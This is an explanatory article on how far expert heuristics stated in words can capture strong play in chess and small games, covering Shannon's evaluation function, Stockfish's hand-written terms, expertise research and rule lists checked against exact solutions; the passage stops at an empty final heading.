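# Can strong game play be captured by understandable rules? Heuristics stated in words, and how far they go in chess and other games

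## The question and the parts of a game-playing program

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that is usually but not always right. Chess players learn much of the game as one-sentence heuristics, such as castling early, putting rooks on open files and avoiding doubled pawns. Programmers wrote the same advice into chess programs from the earliest designs around 1950, and for decades the strongest programs combined it with very fast calculation. Today's best engines, as chess programs are usually called, instead evaluate positions with neural networks. They play far better than any human, and their knowledge is stored in millions of numbers that no person chose. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, as saying that people can still disagree with an engine but can no longer explain why.

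How well could a program play if its only knowledge of good play were heuristics that an expert can state in words? If it falls short of strong play, is the problem the heuristics, the way the program combines them, or its failure to calculate ahead?

Rules can "do well" by two measures, strength and fidelity. Strength is how often a player following the rules wins, and fidelity is how closely the rules reproduce the choices of a particular player, whether an engine or a person. Researchers often measure fidelity by the move-match rate, the share of positions in which the rules and the reference player pick the same move. A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a stronger or more opaque one.

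The two tests can give very different results. A surrogate that matches 39 of an engine's 40 moves but gives away its queen on the other has a move-match rate of 97.5 per cent and still loses the game. Conversely, two players can both win the same winning endgame with quite different moves. When the reference player is human, the score any model can reach is limited because people do not always repeat their own choices in the same position. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Fidelity is also easy to achieve if the description can be any length, since a complete copy of the engine is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Cui and colleagues therefore require a description of a strategy to be compact as well as faithful, although making it more compact tends to make it less faithful.

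### Features, weights and look-ahead

The mathematician Claude Shannon set out most of the working parts in the paper that founded the field. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, observed that most maxims of good play are really claims about how good a position is. "Put rooks on open files" amounts to saying that, other things being equal, a position with a rook on an open file is better than one without. To use the maxim, a program needs a feature: a quantity or a yes/no fact that it can compute from the position, such as the number of isolated pawns (pawns with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file). An evaluation function then turns the features into a single score without playing out any moves. Shannon's illustration was

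$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

Each Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and M for legal moves. Suppose White is a pawn up but has one isolated pawn to Black's none, and eight fewer legal moves. The score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, slightly better for Black despite White's extra pawn. Engines usually give scores in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so this one is −30.

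Shannon described the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates and expected any chess principle to have counterexamples, but his design of adding up separate terms lasted. *Chess*, a university course page (Cafiero, 2026), reproduces the middlegame part of a hand-written evaluation (one whose features people chose and coded) from Stockfish, a free engine among the strongest in the world. This part adds up about ten named terms, including piece values, pawns, mobility, threats, passed pawns, space and the king. Most are computed separately for White and Black, and one side's value is subtracted from the other's. Each term needs its own calculation, whereas Shannon's terms are simple counts. Stockfish now uses a neural network to evaluate positions.

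A weighted sum is one model class, meaning one family of functions for combining the features. An exposed king matters much more while the queens are on the board, but a weighted sum cannot express this unless somebody adds "exposed king with queens on the board" as a feature. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes/no questions, can represent such conditions without the extra feature. So can a neural network, but its weights are hard to interpret.

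Rules can also specify a move directly. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) contains a short logical rule for the fork, a standard tactic: after the move, the moved piece attacks enemy pieces on two different squares. A policy is a function from positions to moves. Any evaluation function also yields a policy if the program tries each legal move and plays the one with the highest resulting score.

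That procedure looks one ply ahead, a ply being one move by one player, and in chess one ply is often not enough. Shannon's example is an exchange of queens. Just after White captures, the formula puts White a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. To avoid such errors, the program can use look-ahead, or search. It plays out possible continuations and compares the positions at the end of them, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's diagram White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The worst outcomes for White after each move are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move and a reply give about a thousand possibilities, and three moves by each side give about a billion. Modern engines limit this growth by discarding most branches early. A searchless network picks its move without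 exploring continuations.

Chess has too many possible positions, roughly 10^43 by Shannon's estimate, for anyone to search the game to the end or store it in full. But for endgames with only a few pieces, programmers have computed tablebases, which hold the exact result of every position. Researchers can check a set of rules against these results.

The remaining part is the source of the rules. They may come from a coach's book, a programmer's guess, statistical fitting to many games, or an attempt to extract them from a stronger player. These sources are easy to combine, as when a person chooses the features and a computer fits the weights. A poor result is hard to interpret because a losing program may lack a feature it needed, give a good feature the wrong weight, combine its features too crudely, or stop calculating one ply too early. The score would be the same in each case, so finding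 the cause requires experiments that change one part at a time.

### Measuring strength

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as one half. If a program rated 1,600 plays an opponent rated 1,500, the conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the program an expected score of 0.64 per game. Over 100 games that is 64 points, for instance from 50 wins, 28 draws and 22 losses. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. FIDE sets this constant at 20 for most established players rated below 2,400. With that value, a win raises the program's rating by 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points and a loss lowers it by 12.8.

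Experimenters mostly use the table to estimate a program's rating from its score. If a rule-based program scores 24 out of 100 against the opponent rated 1,500, its estimated rating is about 200 points lower, near 1,300.

The answer depends on that 1,500. Elo determines only the differences between ratings, so each group of players needs a reference point, and according to the Stockfish documentation, ratings from groups with different reference points are not comparable. A rating of 2,000 therefore means something different on a website, among engines and in tournament chess. Draws also reduce the rating differences between the strongest players. The same documentation describes 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing victory, but in the federation's table that result corresponds to a difference of only about 60 points.

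Centipawns originally measured material, so +100 meant the equivalent of an extra pawn. Stockfish has since rescaled its scores so that +100 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Cui and colleagues use a different conversion from the chess site Lichess, 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368·cp)), where cp is the score in centipawns. It converts a level position to 0.5 and +100 to about 0.59.

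### What "understandable" can mean

People don't necessarily understand a program just because its rules are readable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several ideas that researchers had conflated, and three of them matter for games.

The least demanding standard of understandability is that each part makes sense by itself. Shannon's formula easily meets this standard, since anyone who plays chess can explain why it penalizes doubled pawns. A harder standard is that a person can follow one decision through every step, from the position to the move, in a reasonable time. A still harder one is that a person understands the whole system well enough to predict what it will do in positions it has not been given before. Krishnan and colleagues adopt a definition of interpretability that ends with this ability to predict.

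A person can follow a single decision in a decision tree without understanding the whole tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 end points reaches any decision in ten yes/no questions, but no one keeps all 1,024 outcomes in mind. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure these two kinds of understanding separately. They rewrite each policy as plain step-by-step arithmetic, then use the time it takes to compute one action as a stand-in for the effort of following a decision, and the program's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it.

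Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, cut down trees extracted from neural networks, which they say are often too big for anyone to read. In a simulated moon-landing task, a tree with 1,024 end points earned 90 per cent of the original network's reward, and a version with 32 earned 78 per cent, with a large spread in both cases. The study counted end points but tested no readers, so we can only guess whether people find the small tree easier. Lipton argued that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

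Look-ahead also makes a program's play harder to understand. Shannon noted that the designer of a chess program could in principle work out its move in any position but would never have the time. A program can therefore consist entirely of rules that a club player would agree with and still choose moves that nobody can retrace by hand, because each move depends on a billion applications of those rules.

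Interpretability researchers, who study how AI systems arrive at their outputs, have practical reasons to want readable players anyway. Kohler and colleagues say interpretable policies can be used to formally verify behaviour and to detect misalignment, where a system has learned to pursue something other than what its designers intended. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) makes a case for inspection by having language models write small game-playing networks number by number from the rules of each game, with no training data. Every number has a stated reason, and in a small enough game a computer can check the network against an independent solution in every position. A trained network of any size is usually tested on only a sample of positions.

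There would be little reason to use an opaque network if a player built from stated rules could match it. If the rule-based player is weaker, and the cause is not bad weights or missing look-ahead, the gap gives some idea of how much the network has learned that experts have not put into words.

### Five rules for tic-tac-toe

All of this already turns up in a game that children exhaust in an afternoon. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw. Cui and colleagues give the second player this list:

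1. Complete three in a row if possible.
2. Otherwise, block the opponent's three in a row.
3. Otherwise, take the centre.
4. Otherwise, take a corner.
5. Otherwise, take a side square.

The player goes down the list, uses the first rule that applies, and breaks ties at random. Every rule is readable, and anyone can follow a decision in seconds.

Number the squares 1 to 9, row by row, and let X open in the centre. O takes a corner under rule 4, and from there blocking is enough: O never loses, whatever X tries. Now let X open in corner 1 instead. O takes the centre, which is correct, and X takes the opposite corner:

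```
X . .
. O .
. . X
```

O cannot win immediately and has nothing to block, since its own mark sits between the two Xs. The centre is taken, so O follows rule 4 and plays a corner, say square 3. That threatens 3-5-7, and X has to reply on 7. But this reply gives X two threats at once, 1-4-7 and 7-8-9. O can block only one of them and loses. By symmetry, the other free corner also loses.

Cui and colleagues use the example to explain exploitability, which is how badly a strategy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Against people who always open in the centre, the five rules would never lose, however many games were played. Measuring fidelity would barely reveal the weakness either, because the rules depart from perfect play at only one move of the losing game. Even in this simple example, few people who had just read the five rules would predict the loss, though each rule is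 easy to understand.

Reordering the five rules cannot repair this list. The only safe answer to a corner opening is the centre, so the centre rule must come before the corner and side rules. The only safe answer to a centre opening is a corner, so the corner rule must come before the side rule. But in the position above only a side square saves the game, so the side rule would also have to come before the corner rule, which is impossible.

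One new rule that works here is to make a threat whose forced answer does not give the opponent a double threat. Playing a side square does this. The more obvious rule, "Occupy a square where the opponent could make a double threat", fails because it picks out squares 3 and 7, the two losing moves. The working rule still fits in a sentence, but a beginner would not come up with it. A programmer could also leave the rules alone and store this position with its correct answer as an exception. Garrido Merchán combines tactical rules with a table of such exceptions in his own tic-tac-toe network.

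Or the player could look two moves ahead for each side. The loss takes four plies: O takes a corner, X blocks, O blocks, X wins. A player that keeps the original five rules but rules out any move that loses by force within four plies will reject both corners, drop to rule 5 and draw. It needs no concept of a double threat. But the board has six empty squares, so retracing the decision by hand now means going through up to 360 sequences instead of five rules.

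## Turning coaching advice into features, weights and rules

The tic-tac-toe rules need almost no interpretation, because every square is a corner, a side or the centre. Chess advice is vaguer. "A knight on the rim is dim" and "keep the king safe" are sound, but a programmer using them still has to decide what to count, how much weight to give it, and when it stops mattering.

### A knight on the rim

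The rim is the outer ring of squares. A knight attacks two squares from a corner and three or four from anywhere else on the rim, compared with eight from the middle of the board.

The simplest feature is a yes/no test for a knight on an edge square. Both knights start the game on the first rank, which is also an edge, so the test penalizes undeveloped knights too. Counting the squares the knight attacks gives a finer measure, which rates a corner worse than a3. A stricter count leaves out squares where the knight could not usefully go, such as those guarded by enemy pawns. Alternatively, the programmer can assign a number to every square in a piece-square table.

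Stockfish's programmers used both a table and a strict count. Its 2022 file of piece-square tables, *psqt.cpp*, gives a knight on a3 −61 points in the middlegame and −40 in the endgame, and a knight on c3 6 and −8. These points are the engine's internal units, which are smaller than centipawns.

Two terms in Stockfish's main evaluation file from the same year also affect the score of a knight on the rim. Suppose White has moved only the queen's knight. The first term is a strict count of the squares the knight attacks, leaving out those that hold White's king, queen or unmoved pawns. The knight has five such squares from c3, worth 12 points in the middlegame, and three from a3, worth −3. The second term subtracts 9 points for each king's step between the knight and its own king, which is 18 on c3 and 36 on a3. Together the table and these two terms give 6 + 12 − 18 = 0 on c3 and −61 − 3 −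 36 = −100 on a3. The 100-point penalty is the sum of three terms and doesn't appear in any single line of the code, so anyone who wanted to change it would have to know about all three.

A knight near the edge can still be strong on an outpost, an advanced square that a friendly pawn protects and no enemy pawn can ever attack. Stockfish's code had a rule against edge knights, but it also gave a knight on an outpost 54 points in the middlegame. The programmers made an exception to this too, withholding the bonus on the two outermost files of each wing if, not counting pawns, the knight attacked no enemy piece and at most one enemy piece stood on that half of the board. The 2020 version in the archive of Debian, a free operating system, has the same exception under the name "BadOutpost", worth −7. By 2022 the programmers had changed this to zero in the middlegame, plus 10 points in the endgame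 for every pawn on that wing.

### Keeping the king safe

Whether a king is safe is harder to measure than whether a piece is on the rim of the board. Alan Turing, who designed a chess program on paper with the economist David Champernowne in the late 1940s, counted the moves a queen would have from the king's square and subtracted points accordingly. The more open lines lead to the king, the bigger the penalty. The method ignores whether the opponent has any pieces left to use those lines. Shannon proposed counting attacks on the squares next to the king and weaknesses in the pawns near it.

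Stockfish's programmers kept a running total called king danger. They added 183 points for each poorly defended square around the king, and 1,071 if an enemy rook could safely give check on the next move. They subtracted 100 if a friendly knight guarded a square beside the king, and 873 if the opponent had no queen. Comments beside these lines of code estimate that the missing-queen adjustment added about 24 Elo to the engine's strength, the poorly defended squares about 15, and several other terms about half an Elo point each.

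If the total D exceeded 100, the defending side lost D²/4096 points in the middlegame and D/16 in the endgame. Squaring D makes attackers count for more together than separately. In the middlegame, a total of 500 gives a penalty of 61 points, and a total of 1,000 gives 244. The programmers also built the queen's importance into the feature by hand. If the attacker's queen alone were removed, D would fall from 1,000 to 127 and the middlegame penalty to 3.

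The advice also expires. Shannon's version was that an exposed king is a weakness "until the end game", when the king becomes a useful fighting piece, and he suggested separate programs for the opening, middlegame and endgame. With separate programs the score can jump when a single exchange crosses the boundary. Later programmers avoided the jump by giving most features two weights and blending them:

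$$\text{score} = p\,M + (1-p)\,s\,E$$

M is the total with middlegame weights and E the total with endgame weights. The phase p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board, and s reduces the endgame total in endings that tend to be drawn. In Stockfish's table, a king on g1, where it usually stands after castling, gets 327 points in the middlegame and 45 in the endgame. A king on e4, in the middle of the board, gets 98 and 172. With s = 1, the two squares are equal when 229p = 127(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.36. The king scores higher on g1 when p is above that value and higher on e4 when p is below it. Most coaches would agree that there is a turning point, but none would put that number on it.

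The factor s holds advice of its own. Every chess student learns that endings with bishops on opposite colours are often drawn. If those bishops are the only pieces left besides kings and pawns, with pawns on both wings and no passed pawn for the stronger side, Stockfish's s is 18/64. That cuts the endgame total to little more than a quarter. (A passed pawn is one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to promotion.)

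### When two principles disagree

In the general form that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, gives for evaluation functions, each feature f of a position P has a weight w:

$$\text{score}(P) = w_1 f_1(P) + w_2 f_2(P) + \dots + w_n f_n(P)$$

The weights settle any conflict. In this position it is White's turn to move, with capital letters for White's pieces and N for the knight:

```
8  . . q . . . k .
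7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . n . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . N . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . Q . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White's knight can go to d5, in the centre, or to h5, on the rim, where it attacks the g7 pawn beside Black's king. "Avoid the rim" favours d5 and "attack the enemy king" favours h5. With invented weights of −30 for a knight on the rim and +20 for each attacked square next to the enemy king, h5 scores −30 + 20 = −10 and d5 scores 0, so the program chooses d5. If the second weight is raised to +40, h5 scores +10 and the program chooses h5, even though the two principles are unchanged.

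How the feature is defined can also decide the move. Suppose the programmer replaces the count with a yes/no test, "the knight attacks the area around the king", and includes f6 in that area. Both knight moves attack f6, so both get the bonus. However large the bonus is, the program moves the knight to d5, because only the other move gets the rim penalty.

Neither version accounts for the fact that a knight on h5 prepares queen to g5, threatening mate on g7, or that Black can first attack the knight by playing queen to g4. Plaat notes that evaluation functions in general miss such threats. Shannon left forks out of his list of features because he expected look-ahead to handle them.

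Turing's paper program settled conflicts between principles by ranking them. It compared moves by material first and used positional features only to break ties. Such a program never gives up a pawn for an attack unless look-ahead shows that it will regain the material. In a weighted sum, enough small advantages can outweigh a pawn. Shannon noted that changing the weights changes the program's style, and that high values on positional weaknesses produce a positional player. Neural networks can have similar conflicts without any written principles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports puzzles in which a correct sacrifice appeared in the middle layers of a chess network and the last layers replaced it with a safer move.

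### From Shannon's list to the last hand-written Stockfish

*On The Value of Chess Squares* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) lists Turing and Champernowne's positional criteria, which included the mobility and safety of the pieces, the mobility and safety of the king, and the ability to castle. Shannon's appendix has a longer list of the kind found in strategy manuals: passed pawns, pawns on the wrong colour for one's bishop, rooks on open files and on the seventh rank, and doubled rooks. It also includes advanced knights, "especially if protected by pawn and free from pawn attack", which describes the outpost to which Stockfish assigned 54 points seven decades later. Shannon considered the weights open to debate and believed that experiments should settle them.

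Programmers spent the following decades adding features and adjusting weights. Plaat writes that the teams behind Chinook, a championship checkers program, and Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked for years on their evaluation functions. A change that fixed a weakness in one kind of position could create one in another kind.

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation had thirteen named terms by 2022. The table groups the four terms for individual kinds of piece.

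| Term | What it scores | Example, in internal units (middlegame, endgame) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Piece values and piece-square tables | Knight on c3 instead of a3: 67, 32 |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops | |
| Pawns | Pawn structure, such as isolated and doubled pawns | |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens | How well each piece stands | Rook on an open file: 49, 26 |
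| Mobility | Useful squares each piece attacks | Knight with eight such squares: 37, 26 |
| King safety | Pawn shelter and king danger | No pawns on the king's wing: −19, −97 |
| Threats | Attacks on vulnerable enemy pieces | Attack on an undefended piece: 72, 40 |
| Passed pawns | Pawns with a clear run to promotion | Passed pawn on the sixth rank: 166, 184 |
| Space | Safe squares in the centre of one's own half | |
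| Winnable | How hard the advantage will be to convert | Pawns on both wings: 21 in the endgame |

The constants at the top of the main file contain about 240 numbers, 132 of them for mobility. The piece-square tables hold another 416. Even without the numbers inside the formulas or in the separate files for pawn structure and material, that makes more than 650, compared with seven in Shannon's illustrative formula.

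A coach would recognise nearly all the headings and most of the individual bonuses. "TrappedRook" is a penalty for a rook shut in by its own king, and it doubles if the king can no longer castle. Rooks earn more on a fully open file than on one with an enemy pawn, as manuals advise. The numbers are harder to match to a coach's advice. In the king-danger total, a knight that attacks the area around the king has a weight of 76 and a queen only 14. The queen's weight looks far too low, but it makes sense alongside other terms, which add danger for her safe checks and subtract 873 points if the attacker has no queen. Other numbers have no obvious explanation, such as the deduction of 110 at the start of the winnable term. In the endgame, a passed pawn on the second rank gets 38 points and one on the third rank gets 36, even though the pawn on the third rank is closer to promotion.

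Two thresholds in the code express no chess knowledge and only save time, by letting the engine skip several terms when one side is already far ahead. Many weights also shifted slightly between the 2020 and 2022 versions. The knight's weight in an attack went from 81 to 76, and its outpost bonus from 56 to 54. A coach could hardly have an opinion on changes this small, but automatic tuning produces them. The Chess Programming Wiki's *ZW Rybka Fruit*, which compares two older engines, infers from Rybka's "unnatural" values that a computer had probably set them.

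The same division appears in a much smaller engine. The Chess Programming Wiki's *CPW-Engine eval* states its principles in words before the code, including "develop the pieces" and "castle if possible". Another principle is that the engine should take some account of how piece values change as pawns disappear, which the code implements as two rows of numbers. A knight loses 20 points if its side has no pawns and gains 12 if it has all eight. A rook gains 15 with no pawns and loses 9 with eight. Many coaches teach the direction of both changes, but the programmer supplied the amounts, four points per pawn for the knight and three for the rook.

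Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation in two steps. According to *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021), version 12 introduced a neural network that they had trained to predict the hand-written evaluation's score after a moderate amount of look-ahead, so the network first learned from rules plus calculation. For a while the engine used both the network and the hand-written rules, and the 2022 code still used the rules in positions with a large material imbalance. The developers deleted the rules in version 16.1. They still choose some of the network's inputs, while training determines how the network uses them. They added inputs for which pieces are under threat in version 18 and for pairs of pawns in version 19.

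### Testing maxims against games

Since each maxim is a claim about averages, researchers can check it against results. Soon after Shannon's paper appeared, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater tested mobility this way in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), using 380 master games in which neither side had won material by move 20. White's results improved almost linearly with the number of moves available to White relative to Black. But mobility predicted single games poorly. Guessing at random gave an error score of 89 per hundred games, ranking the games by mobility reduced it to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55.

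Slater also found a correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space, so they were nearly the same concept. A program that rewards both in full counts much of the same advantage twice. This also happens with the knight on a3, where the table and the mobility count both penalize its lack of squares. Tuning can correct the total by lowering one weight, but then neither weight shows how much a coach's concept is worth by itself.

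The best-known maxim to survive this kind of test concerns the bishop pair, two bishops against an opponent who has lost at least one. In 1999 Larry Kaufman, later a grandmaster, compared material balances across a large collection of master games and put the pair's average value at about half a pawn. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) reports that his 2022 scale of piece values still treats the pair as a separate condition. A program needs only one extra yes/no feature to account for the pair.

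The traditional piece values are also close to those estimated from the play of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself with no human advice. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) used the results of the program's fast games to estimate values, in pawns, of 3.05 for the knight, 3.33 for the bishop, 5.63 for the rook and 9.5 for the queen. The traditional values are 3, 3, 5 and 9. Turing had already valued the bishop at half a pawn more than the knight.

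The maxim against putting knights on the rim also holds on average. Gupta and colleagues trained a small network on positions from grandmaster games to predict Stockfish's score from only a piece's type, colour and square. Knights scored lowest in the corners and generally gained value as they advanced. But grandmasters often had a reason for putting a knight on the rim, so the data may understate how bad a knight on a random edge square would be.

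Tang and colleagues measured how much such a table misses. They defined a piece's value in a position as the change in Stockfish's score when they removed the piece. On grandmaster games from 2023, networks that received only the piece and its square were wrong by 78 centipawns on average. A larger network that also received an encoding of the whole board was wrong by 65. In two positions with a black bishop on g7, the square-only networks valued the bishop at 539 centipawns both times, while the larger network gave 453 when it was stuck behind White's pawns and 950 when it was active. So context matters, but both networks missed much of what makes a piece good or bad in a particular position. The larger network reduced the average error by only 16 per cent, and 65 centipawns is still more than the bishop pair is worth.

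### What experts leave unsaid

If a maxim is right on average but often wrong by half a pawn, strong players must also be using something else. John Watson, an international master, argued in *Secrets of Modern Chess Strategy* (1998) that modern masters had largely stopped choosing moves by general rules, which he called "rule independence". In many lines of the Sicilian Defence, for example, Black accepts a backward pawn, condemned in older manuals, in return for active pieces. Masters also put knights on the rim when the position calls for it.

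A weighted sum handles part of this. When Black's extra mobility outweighs the penalty for the backward pawn, the program accepts the pawn, as the master does. Watson's stronger point is that the pawn's weakness depends on the rest of the position. If White can never attack it, the pawn may not be weak at all, and a fixed weight will be wrong however carefully someone tunes it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, went further in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that beginners follow rules, such as the standard piece values, while experts stop using rules and respond directly to situations they recognise. On this view, an expert asked for reasons gives rules that a beginner could have used, and a program built from those rules plays like a beginner. As evidence, they had the international master Julio Kaplan play very fast chess against a slightly weaker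 master while adding up numbers read out at about one a second. He more than held his own. This suggests that a master can play well with little conscious reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that his brain wasn't doing something rule-like, since people also apply the grammar of their own language without thinking about it.

William Chase and Herbert Simon gave the most concrete account of what the missing knowledge might be in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He was evidently remembering familiar groups of pieces, since a better general memory would have helped with random positions too.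 Later studies estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of such patterns. Only three people took part in the original study, but later experiments confirmed the main effect and found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards.

Simon and the Dreyfus brothers agreed that experts know more than they say, but disagreed about what form this unspoken knowledge takes. Simon thought that a pattern suggests a move, so it is a rule of the kind "in this situation, consider that". The difficulty is that there are so many of these rules and no one has written them down. Shannon had similarly thought that a master had hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations available, and he saw no reason why a program could not use them too, given a formidable amount of analysis.

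This supports the usual reply to Watson, that a long list of exceptions is still a list of rules. Stockfish's exception for idle knights on the edge is the sort of qualification a master might give in conversation, and it took a few lines of code. The reply is right about what programs can contain, although a list covers only the exceptions that somebody has noticed. The resulting program can also be hard to understand. Each exception is readable, but adding it changes what the other weights should be, and nobody can tell from reading several hundred numbers which move the program will prefer.

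The grandmaster Jonathan Rowson, whom Tang and colleagues quote, says that what makes a piece good includes "elusive ideas like 'coordination' and 'harmony'". Coaches often use these words, and pupils learn what they mean from examples. Shannon pointed out in 1950 that a person can grasp a general idea from one or two positions and apply it elsewhere, whereas a computer needs an exact description that includes every limitation and special case. "A knight on the rim is dim" may work well for people because pupils already supply most of the exceptions themselves.

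## Rule lists checked on every position of small games and endgames

In a small game, a computer can compare a list of rules with the exact solution and count the positions where the list is wrong. Nobody can count the exceptions to a full set of chess maxims, because in most chess positions nobody knows for certain which moves are right.

Garrido Merchán did this count for six small games and then tried the same method on two chess endgames. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the networks. It received the rules of each game, a way of encoding positions and a finished tic-tac-toe network as an example. It could also run code, including programs that solved the smaller games completely.

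### Ranked conditions and stored exceptions

Each network is a ranked list of rules in arithmetic form. For tic-tac-toe the list is: win, block, make a double threat, stop a double threat, take the centre, take the corner opposite the opponent's, take any corner, take a side. Every legal move *a* gets a score:

$$z_a = W_1\varphi_1(a) + W_2\varphi_2(a) + \dots + W_k\varphi_k(a)$$

Here φ₁(a) is 1 if the move meets the first condition and 0 otherwise, and the later conditions are scored the same way. Each weight is at least a hundred times the next, so a winning move outscores a move that blocks, makes a double threat and takes the centre. This extends Turing's ranking of material above position to every rule on the list.

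The language model then compared the list's choices with the exact solution. Wherever the list picked a move that gave away a win or a draw, the model stored the whole position with a correct move. A stored exception carries a bonus larger than all the rules together, so it always decides the move. Garrido Merchán checked every position and confirmed that all six networks play perfectly with these exceptions.

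| Game | Positions | Exceptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles of up to 7 | 512 | 0 | 0% |
| Wythoff's game, two piles of up to 7 | 64 | 57 | 89% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 1.8% |
| Dots and Boxes, 2×2 boxes | 4,095 | 556 | 13.6% |
| Connect Four, 4×5 board, three in a row wins | 104,399 | 751 | 0.72% |
| Othello, 4×4 board | 45,387 | 2,537 | 5.6% |

One rule decides Nim, with no exceptions. On each turn a player takes any number of objects from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. A pile of up to seven objects can be written as a sum of 4, 2 and 1, using each at most once. With best play on both sides, the player to move loses exactly when the 4s, the 2s and the 1s each occur an even number of times across all the piles. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 2+1, 4 and 4+1, which leaves the 2 unpaired, so the player to move can win by taking two objects from the pile of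 three.

In Wythoff's game a player may also take the same number from both piles. The network stores an answer for every position that can be won, so by this measure its rules contribute nothing. Yet a short rule gives the losing pairs, which are (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7), (6, 10) and so on. Each pair begins with the smallest number not yet used, and the gap between its two numbers grows by one each time. Garrido Merchán shows that a network of fixed size cannot compute this pattern for piles of every size, because the formula behind it contains an irrational number. The 57 exceptions reflect what this kind of network can compute easily, and are weak evidence of what a person can put into words.

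In Dots and Boxes, players take turns drawing edges, and whoever completes a box scores it and moves again. "Complete a box when you can" is a good maxim, but it needs many exceptions because it is sometimes better to leave a box so that the opponent has to open a larger group. Rules for Othello also need many exceptions. Many Connect Four positions depend on completing or blocking a line, which a rule can detect immediately, but Othello has no comparable feature.

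The number of exceptions also depends on who chose the rules. When Claude Opus 5 worked separately from the same instructions, its rules for Dots and Boxes needed 367 exceptions, compared with 556 for the original rules. The counts were closer for small Othello (2,474 and 2,537) and identical for small Connect Four (751).

A low share of exceptions can make a list look better than it is. A position that is already lost never needs an exception, since every move there counts as equally good. The count also includes positions that a player following the rules would never reach. A single wrong answer can matter a lot if it comes up early in many games. Without any exceptions, the rules for small Connect Four are right in more than 99 per cent of positions, but the paper doesn't report how many games they would win that way.

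### Rook and queen against a bare king

In the two chess endgames, White has a king and either a rook or a queen against a lone king. Both are among the first endgames that beginners learn. White can force mate from every position with White to move, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen.

The rook network ranks its conditions roughly as a coach might. It gives mate if possible, avoids stalemate, moves the rook to a square where it cannot be captured and shrinks the area open to the black king, and otherwise brings up its own king. Garrido Merchán checked both networks on every position. He then played 3,000 games with each against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network.

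| | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with White to move | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Legal move chosen | 100% | 100% |
| Mates in one found | 84.9% | 100% |
| Moves that bring the quickest forced mate closer | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Games won | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5 per cent of games, and nearly all the rest ran past a 40-move limit. The queen network never lost its queen or gave stalemate, but it failed to mate in time in more than nine games out of ten.

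Garrido Merchán attributes the collapse to small error rates compounding over a long plan. A player who finds the right move 95 per cent of the time will find sixteen in a row only 44 per cent of the time. But the rook network won far more often than this kind of calculation predicts. It won 17 of the 3,000 games, whereas if it had needed sixteen successes in a row at 6.99 per cent each, its chance of winning a game would have been about 3 in 10¹⁹. Some games start close to mate, and a move that makes no progress usually just delays White, who can try again on the next turn.

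Compounding better explains errors that White cannot undo. If White had only a 2.2 per cent risk of losing the rook on each move, White would lose it in about 59 per cent of 40-move games, close to the observed figure.

The drop from perfect play to 0.57 per cent also reflects two changes in the experiment. First, these endgame networks had only their rules, whereas every small-game network also had stored exceptions, apart from Nim's, which didn't need any. Second, a move in the small games was correct if it kept the best result the player could force, but in the endgames Garrido Merchán counted only moves that shortened the quickest forced mate.

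The queen network never gives away a win, so it is perfect by the standard used for the small games. White is winning in every position and can spoil the win only by losing the queen or giving stalemate, and the network does neither. It still wins fewer than one game in ten, because play in a chess endgame can keep returning to earlier positions. In the small games, Nim piles only shrink and boards only fill up, so a player who never gives away a win eventually wins. A chess player also needs a way to tell whether the win is getting closer.

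### Is the architecture to blame?

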